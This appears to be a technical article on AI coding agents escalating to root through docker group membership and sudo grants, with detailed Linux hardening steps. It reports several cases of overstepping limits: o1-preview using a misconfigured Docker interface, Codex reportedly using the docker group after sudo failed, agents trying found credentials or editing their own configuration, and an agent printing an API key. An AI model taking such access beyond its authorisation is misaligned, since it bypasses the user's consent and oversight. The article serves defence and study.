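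Without information about authorization, none of the ten models passed more than 16% of the pairs. These low scores are weak evidence about the models, because the two halves of a pair look alike without that information. A model that complies with probability *p* in each half, independently, passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25% and is zero if the model always complies or always refuses.

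When given the information, the best models passed 67% to 73% of pairs. That is a large improvement, but they still failed roughly three in ten in a setting with clear written rules. Not every failure is dangerous, since a model also fails if it refuses something the rules allow.

An agent on a developer's machine usually has less information. It can list its groups and sudo rules, which show what the account can do, but nothing on the machine records why someone granted them.

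### Two cases involving Docker

#### o1-preview in a broken exercise

OpenAI described the earlier case in its September 2024 system card for the o1 models. In a hacking exercise, o1-preview had to break into a program running in a container and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test set-up kept the container from starting. While looking for the cause, the model found that a configuration mistake had given it access to the Docker interface of the machine hosting the exercise, and it used that interface to obtain the text.

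OpenAI called the behaviour benign, the sort of administration and troubleshooting it expects from a model, and said its infrastructure had stayed secure. It also saw some elements of power seeking in the episode, because when the model couldn't reach its goal in the intended way, it acquired more access and reached the goal another way.

Here a model recognised what it could do with control of a Docker daemon, though it was only partly unprompted. OpenAI had told it to look for weaknesses, and a model doing a hacking exercise has good reason to examine whatever it can reach. But nobody had told it to go beyond the target to the machine that hosted it.

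#### Codex and the docker group

The second case is closer to ordinary work. In late May 2026 a user posted on X that Codex had found a "workaround" for not having sudo on his PC. *Son Luong*, a profile on the AI news tracker TraeAI, names the user and dates the item to 31 May.

The blog post *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents* retells the case at second hand. By its account, Codex was running without a live terminal and needed administrator rights, but its attempts to get them in the normal way failed. Codex then noticed that the user belonged to the docker group and used this to replace a live system configuration with a backup copy. When the user later asked how it had done this, Codex answered that sudo was unavailable but the docker group gave it equivalent access.

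If that is accurate, Codex found an ordinary configuration that amounted to root access while doing someone's everyday work, and recognized it as such. The claim is plausible because GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, could already become root through the docker group when told to. But the evidence is thin. The user did not publish a full log, and one commenter in thunderbong's discussion called the story fake for that reason. OpenAI did not respond there in the first six hours.

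It is also unclear what the user had asked for. The blog post describes it only as "a system debugging or automation task". Some readers inferred from the files involved that it concerned the computer's login screen. One commenter called the original request the interesting question, but nobody in the discussion knew what it was.

Other commenters told similar stories. One runs Claude in a virtual machine, where it was not permitted to upload a change to his project. Claude looked for another way and tried a GitHub login it found there, which failed only because that login was also read-only. Another recalls a coding assistant, probably Copilot, writing in its reasoning that the user had forgotten to give it access to a folder and that it had changed its own configuration to get in. Nobody has verified either story, and people seldom post about uneventful sessions.

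#### Why there is no rate

None of these studies reports how often agents use a configuration whose equivalence to root is hidden. ToolPrivBench describes every tool to the agent, the permission-denied runs in *Agent Meltdowns* use passwordless sudo, and CircumEval leaves no route to root. The o1-preview and Codex cases show at most that such behaviour can happen.

Nor can anyone work the rate out from the existing figures. For an agent that has met a refusal, the probability of unprompted use is

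P(continues) × P(finds the grant, if it continues) × P(uses the grant, if it finds it).

CircumEval suggests that the first factor can be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on the task and the wording of the request. Tests in which researchers told models to gain access suggest that the second could be high for something as visible as the docker group, although an agent with an ordinary task may not look as hard. Nobody has measured the third, so even if the first two were both 90%, the product could be anything from 0% to 81%.

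The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could repeat the permission-denied runs with an account that has no sudo rights but belongs to the docker group, and count how often the agent reads the file through the Docker daemon.

### Misalignment or troubleshooting

People disagree about what to call such behaviour. Several commenters in thunderbong's discussion thought the Codex case counted as misalignment, which means that a model pursues something other than what its users or developers want. One wrote that a security hole "should not be seen as permission to exploit". Another argued that the user had implicitly set a boundary by not granting sudo, and that it didn't matter which trick the agent used to cross it.

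Others saw ordinary troubleshooting on a badly configured machine. One agreed that agents do the wrong thing in these cases but thought the word "misalignment" was misleading, because the agent is overcoming obstacles to a task the user set. A few blamed Docker and wanted it changed instead of the model. Some were pleased and hoped developers wouldn't train the behavior away.

Whether the user authorised the access matters more here than what the access is called. One commenter recalled gaining sudo on a shared build server in the same way more than ten years ago, when he was newly hired and his manager had forgotten to give him access. His method was much like the one Codex reportedly used, but it would be hard to call it a breach because he had asked his manager first.

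By that standard, the clearest breaches are the CircumEval runs where the user had ruled out workarounds and the agent used one anyway, though the ambiguous wording excuses some of them. An agent that uses passwordless sudo to read a file the user has asked about is arguably doing its job with the rights it was given, at least if the user is also the person who granted them. The GPT-5.4 agent used the same sudo rights, but it went beyond anything the request could have covered when it printed an API key along with the value.

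The o1-preview case falls between these. The exercise authorised an attack on the target, which did not include the machine hosting the exercise. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, which is fair as a description of the outcome, because the model took only the text it was supposed to find. The description is less convincing on the question of permission, because the same access would have let the model interfere with the exercise itself.

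Whether Codex acted appropriately depends on what the user had asked it to do, which isn't public. If he had asked it to restore the system configuration from the backup, the result was what he wanted, and only the method is in question. If he had asked it to find out why something wasn't working, he would probably have expected to decide for himself whether to overwrite a system file.

The settings also matter, because OpenAI's defaults include both a sandbox and an approval policy. If the user approved the Docker command, he authorised it, though perhaps without realising what it would do. If he had turned approvals off, as one commenter assumed, he had agreed to let Codex run commands without asking, which is less than agreeing to let it replace system files as root. The sandbox may even have been on, since security researchers reported that July that sandboxed Codex agents could reach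 the Docker socket.

The best argument for calling this troubleshooting is that sudo may fail without a terminal because there is nowhere to type a password, whatever the policy allows. Codex could have taken the refusal as a technical fault, and the user may well have had full sudo rights. But entering the password also confirms that the user is present and agrees, and the docker group gives the same power without that confirmation. An agent that treats sudo and the docker group as interchangeable removes the user from the decision, even if it is trying to help.

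It also makes the agent easier for others to misuse. One commenter pointed out that if an agent does something for its user without hesitation, it will also do it for a prompt injection.

Codex could have avoided the dispute by reporting that sudo had failed and that it could make the change through the docker group instead, then waiting for permission. One commenter wanted agents to do this, partly because the user would then learn about access he had probably forgotten about.

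## Closing the paths and checking that they stay closed

An operator who has found a path to root can delete the grant that allows it, give the agent its own account, run containers without a root daemon, or move the agent into a virtual machine. The later measures take more effort but leave fewer paths open, and most machines need a combination.

### Removing the grant

An administrator removes an account from the `docker` group with `sudo gpasswd -d NAME docker`. An agent that is already running stays in the group until it restarts. `sudo visudo` edits the sudo policy and checks the syntax before saving, so that a typing mistake doesn't disable sudo for everyone.

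Docker commands then fail, along with any editor extension or test script that calls them. A developer with full sudo rights can still run them by typing a password. If nobody remembers why the grant exists, removing it may not disrupt anyone's work, and an administrator can restore it in a minute.

Removing a grant doesn't undo what somebody has already done with it. A container already started with a host directory attached keeps running with access to that directory. An account that has used root's powers may also have left behind a new sudo rule or set-user-ID program. If there is any sign that an agent used the grant, reinstalling the machine is safer than searching for such changes, because root can also alter the logs.

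Deleting grants also can't fully protect a machine if the agent runs under the account of the developer who administers it. The agent can edit the start-up files for the shell where the developer later types their sudo password. Since the developer needs sudo, the agent has to run under a different account.

### A separate account

On Debian and Ubuntu, `sudo adduser --disabled-password agent` creates an account that doesn't allow password login. The account has none of the developer's sudo rules, login keys or administrative groups, although a sudo rule for all users would still apply to it.

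The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends something similar for agents in general. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, its interim advice, published on 20 August 2026, is that each agent should have a unique identity, distinct from any human user, and only the permissions its task requires. Credentials for other services should expire as soon as is practical. A separate identity also makes the logs more useful, since the system otherwise records the agent's commands under the developer's name.

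The developer loses some convenience. An agent built into an editor normally runs under the account of whoever opened the editor, so it may have to run in a terminal or over SSH instead. It also needs its own copy of the project, from which the developer collects finished changes. Sharing one directory is easier, but it lets the agent change a build script just before the developer runs it.

A separate account can still read or change anything open to every user. Ubuntu has made new home directories private since version 21.04, but an upgraded machine may have older ones that any account can read. `ls -ld /home/NAME` shows the permissions, and `chmod 750 /home/NAME` closes the directory to other users.

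The hardest path to close is through the code the agent writes. When developers run that code in their own terminals, it runs with their permissions. Reviewing the changes first helps, but running the tests under the agent's account is more dependable.

### Rootless mode, step by step

A new account can't use the host's Docker daemon, and adding it to the docker group would undo the separation. Rootless mode gives the account its own daemon. For example, an agent with user ID 1001 might have the 65,536 IDs from 100000 upwards reserved for it.

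1. A helper program running as the agent asks the kernel for a user namespace, in which user numbers have different meanings from those on the host. The first process inside gets every Linux capability, but these powers apply only to resources that belong to the namespace.
2. A program called `newuidmap` checks the reserved range in `/etc/subuid` and sets up the translation. Number 0 inside becomes 1001 on the host. Any other number *n* becomes 100000 + *n* − 1, so user 999 in a container is user 100998 on the host. (`newuidmap` needs extra powers to do this, so it belongs in the results of the earlier search for such programs.)
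3. The Docker daemon starts inside the namespace as user 0. It can mount filesystems and create networks for its containers, because those belong to the namespace.
4. When a container opens a host file, the kernel translates the user number and applies the ordinary permissions. If someone shares the host's `/etc` with a container, the container's root user reaches it as user 1001 and can't change the sudo policy.

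Docker's older option, remapping, also uses a user namespace, and people easily confuse it with rootless mode. With remapping, the daemon still runs as root, according to Docker's *Rootless mode*.

| Mode | Daemon runs as | Root in a container is, on the host | Control of the socket gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Root | Root | Root |
| Remapped | Root | An otherwise unused number, such as 100000 | Root |
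| Rootless | The agent, 1001 | The agent, 1001 | The agent's own powers |

User namespace remapping doesn't protect the host from whoever controls the Docker socket, because Docker lets them turn it off for individual containers. An agent that starts its own containers therefore needs rootless mode.

#### What rootless mode costs

Existing images and stored data stay with the old daemon, so the agent has to build or download its images again. Files that containers create in the project may belong to user IDs such as 100998, and the agent can't always delete those files from its ordinary shell.

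Docker enforces limits on memory and processor use only with systemd and version 2 of control groups. Otherwise, it ignores them, and a runaway build can use all the machine's memory even if the operator set a maximum. When both conditions are met, `docker info` shows `systemd` as the "Cgroup Driver". Even then, ordinary users can typically limit only memory and the number of processes.

Ordinary users also can't normally open network ports below 1024. Docker describes a system setting that lifts this restriction for every user, so moving a test server from port 80 to port 8080 is usually better. An unofficial setup guide by pcmagik lists several features that don't work at all, including AppArmor restrictions on containers, networks that span several Docker hosts, and keeping Docker's data on an NFS network drive. A container configured to use the host's network gets the rootless namespace's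 network instead, which is an advantage.

The daemon runs as a service belonging to one user. Docker doesn't support running it as a system-wide service, even under an ordinary account, according to Docker's *Tips*. The service may also fail to start if an administrator switches to the agent's account with sudo, because sudo doesn't create a full login session. Docker suggests logging in over SSH or with `machinectl shell agent@` instead.

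#### What the agent can still reach

The rootless daemon can change anything the agent's account can change. Like the root daemon, it runs outside the harness's sandbox, so sandboxed commands with access to its socket can edit the agent's files outside the sandbox, possibly including the harness's settings. The operator can keep those settings in a file that only root can write to, if the harness supports one.

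Under the developer's account, rootless mode achieves much less, because the path through the developer's start-up files stays open.

### Do user namespaces weaken the kernel?

Some administrators object that rootless mode swaps one risk for another. Only root could once call much of the kernel code that mounts filesystems and filters network traffic. Now a process with capabilities in its own user namespace can call a good deal of that code, so a bug in it can give an ordinary user root on the host.

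Linux distributions have taken the objection seriously. Debian kept user namespaces switched off for ordinary users until Debian 11, released in 2021. In Ubuntu 24.04, AppArmor withholds capabilities from a program inside a new user namespace unless the program has a profile that allows them. Ubuntu supplies a profile for the helper that Docker's package installs. `sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` prints 1 if the restriction is on. If rootless mode fails to start, adding a profile for the one program that needs it exposes much less than switching the restriction off for the whole machine.

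For an agent that has to run containers, rootless mode is still the better choice. Membership of the docker group always gives root, by design, whereas a kernel bug gives it only until someone installs the update. The objection is stronger for an agent that never uses containers, which would gain nothing from the extra exposure. But before disabling user namespaces completely, an operator should check whether anything else needs them, since Claude Code's sandbox on Linux normally does.

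User namespaces also leave every container sharing the host's kernel. Unmitigated Risk's *The Rise of the Accidental Insider and the AI Attacker* argues that this is the real weakness, and that only a separate kernel deals with it.

### A separate virtual machine

A hypervisor is a program that uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep a virtual machine and its kernel separate from the host. Red Hat (2026) contrasts this with OpenShell, a tool that restricts agents but shares a kernel with them. An attack on that shared kernel could corrupt OpenShell's enforcement as well as bypass it. In a virtual machine, the same attack affects only the virtual machine's own kernel.

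The agent can therefore have full sudo rights and a standard Docker daemon inside the machine without having root on the host. This is often the simplest arrangement for open-ended work, because the agent can install what it needs without the operator having to vet each program.

Giving each agent its own virtual machine mainly takes memory and startup time. According to a post on Docker's blog, one virtual machine needs about 4 GB of memory and four processors, and takes 30 to 60 seconds to start. Ten agents would therefore need about 40 GB. Systemd-nspawn, a lightweight container tool, needs about 10 MB per agent and starts in under a second. The post recommends small virtual machines of the kind Docker sells, and its figures for larger ones come from a single program, Lima, so many projects could manage with less. Several agents can share a machine, but any agent with root on it can interfere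 with the others.

A virtual machine leaves some ways out. If the host shares the project directory with it and the developer runs the code on the host, the agent can again act through the developer's account. The agent can also use any credentials inside the machine wherever the network allows. Anthropic recommends keeping credentials out, because those that never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it. An agent that also has a process on the host in the `libvirt` group can control the virtual machine from outside. Hypervisors also have flaws, so they need updates.

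#### How much isolation official advice asks for

The NCSC's advice includes a scale for isolating computing resources, which according to Turner runs from an agent working alongside other programs with no isolation to one on dedicated hardware. An organisation first decides how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk to accept. The NCSC warns that agents may find configuration weaknesses and escape a sandbox, so it encourages several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is provisional and that formal guidance will replace it.

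The chipmaker NVIDIA advises using virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Large companies that host AI models typically already use small virtual machines or gVisor, according to Marchand and colleagues, while much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers because they are faster and more compatible.

Not every job needs a separate kernel. An agent that edits a website under its own account, with no containers or sudo, has few ways to harm the host. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and runs code from them for hours without supervision is a much better candidate for a virtual machine.

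### What instructions can do

An operator can also tell the agent not to use a grant, for example by writing "If a step needs administrator rights, stop and tell me which step and why." Such instructions are easy to add, and in the CircumEval experiments, telling agents to stop and report was very effective on some tasks. Instructions are most useful where the operator can't remove a grant yet.

The grant remains, however, and the operating system does not enforce the instruction. A prompt injection or a mistake can override it. Turner reports that the NCSC also considers long tasks, where the harness may drop an important constraint when it shortens the earlier conversation to make room, so critical instructions may need repeating. The NCSC advises, "Do not rely on prompting alone". The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), written for organisations that test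 agents' hacking abilities, also cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

### One workstation from start to finish

Dana, an invented developer, has a workstation running Ubuntu 24.04. Her coding agent runs under her own account and regularly needs to build containers and install packages. The inspection finds that her account belongs to the `docker`, `sudo` and `libvirt` groups, and that a sudo rule lets the account run the package installer, `apt-get`, without a password. She also owns a script in `/opt/tools` that root runs every night.

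Dana creates the account `agent` and gives it a copy of the project. She runs `grep agent /etc/subuid /etc/subgid` to confirm that the account has a reserved range of user numbers, and installs the `uidmap` and `docker-ce-rootless-extras` packages. She then opens a proper login session as `agent` and runs `dockerd-rootless-setuptool.sh install` to set up the rootless daemon. Back in her own account, she runs `sudo loginctl enable-linger agent` so that the daemon keeps running when `agent` has no open session.

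The agent can now build containers. Most of the packages it installs are for the project, so it can install them inside a container image. There the installer runs as the container's root user, which is only the `agent` user on the host. The agent can also install Python and JavaScript packages in its own directories without root. For software that has to be on the workstation itself, such as a graphics driver, the agent gives Dana a list, and she installs what she agrees with.

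Dana decides to use rootless mode for her own containers too. She moves the data she needs and turns off the root daemon with `sudo systemctl disable --now docker.service docker.socket`. She includes the socket because a request to it could start the daemon again. She then leaves the docker group, deletes the rule for `apt-get`, and makes root the owner of the nightly script and its directory.

| Grant | Before, running as Dana | After, running as `agent` |
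|---|---|---|
| `docker` group | Root, through the daemon | Not a member; has a rootless daemon with only its own powers |
| Sudo rule for `apt-get` | Root, through package scripts | No rule; installs packages inside containers |
| `sudo` group | Possible root, through Dana's start-up files | Not a member; can't change Dana's files |
| `libvirt` group | Root, through the daemon | Not a member |
| Nightly script | Root, when the script next ran | Can't write to the script or its directory |
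| Project files | Dana's powers, when she ran the code | The same, unless she runs the code as `agent` |
| Reserved user numbers | Available to Dana's account but not needed | In use, so more kernel code is within reach |

The project files are the most important path left. Dana runs the tests as `agent` and reads the changes before she copies them into her own directory. She may still miss something, but the agent can no longer become root on its own.

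This arrangement would fail if the project needed to load kernel modules, or if its tests depended on a privileged container with access to real hardware. A virtual machine would work for loading kernel modules and often for the hardware tests, and the agent could still use both `apt-get` and a standard Docker daemon inside it. Dana would then have to keep her own login keys out of the virtual machine.

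### Checking the result

The inspection has to run again in a fresh session, through the agent's own shell tool. On Dana's workstation, `id` should not list the `docker`, `sudo` or `libvirt` groups, and `docker info -f '{{.SecurityOptions}}'` should include `name=rootless`. From her own account, `sudo -l -U agent` should show that `agent` may not run sudo, and `ps -o user,args -C dockerd` should show no daemon running as root.

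Some results will look alarming even though the setup is correct. For example, the search for writable sockets will find a `docker.sock` under `/run/user/1001`, which is the agent's own.

Dana should check by inspecting the configuration rather than by trying to become root or asking the agent to try. An attempt may fail only because someone made a mistake in it, and one that succeeds may damage the machine. Asking the agent would also give it permission to look for ways around the limits she has just set.

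#### Logging what remains

The agent's account has no sudo rights, so any entry for it in `journalctl -t sudo` records a failed attempt. One or two may be ordinary troubleshooting, but Dana can still use them to see which tasks run into a permission limit, and perhaps which package she forgot to install.

If an operator has to leave the agent a sudo rule, the same log shows when it was used. The rootless daemon's logs can help explain an accident, but they are poor evidence about an agent under suspicion, because the agent controls that daemon and can change what it records. According to Turner, the NCSC advises protecting logs and, where possible, making them impossible to alter. Sending a copy to another machine, where the agent has no account, largely achieves this.

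The Linux audit system can also record changes to the grants themselves. Once an administrator has installed it, `sudo auditctl -w /etc/group -p wa -k grants` records each change to the list of groups, and the same command with `/etc/sudoers.d` covers most added sudo rules. `sudo ausearch -k grants` shows the records. Audit rules added this way last only until the next restart, so permanent ones belong in `/etc/audit/rules.d`.

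#### When to repeat the inspection

| When | What may have changed | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| After installing or upgrading software | Groups, services and programs with extra powers | Group memberships, the sudo policy, sockets and set-user-ID programs |
| After changing an image or Compose file | The container's user, host directories and capabilities | The settings of the running container |
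| After updating the harness | Sandbox defaults, permission rules and helper programs | Whether the sandbox is on, and what runs outside it |
| After adding a scheduled job or service | Scripts that run under other accounts | Who can write to each script and its directory |
| Once a month | Changes that nobody mentioned | Everything |

The monthly interval is a judgement rather than an established standard. New holes appeared quickly in Baldwin's study, so a yearly check would probably leave some open for a long time. A machine that changes every day may need a daily scan.

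An administrator can save the output of the first clean inspection in a directory that only root can read, then use `diff` to compare later results with it, which is easier than interpreting each result afresh. Most differences will come from updates. If one shows a new path to root that nobody can explain, the administrator should stop the agent before investigating. On Dana's workstation, `sudo systemctl stop user-1001.slice` ends the agent's login sessions, its Docker daemon and its containers. The NCSC notes that stopping an agent may also mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model. In Dana's case, it also means revoking any credentials the agent held for other machines, because a job it started elsewhere would keep running.
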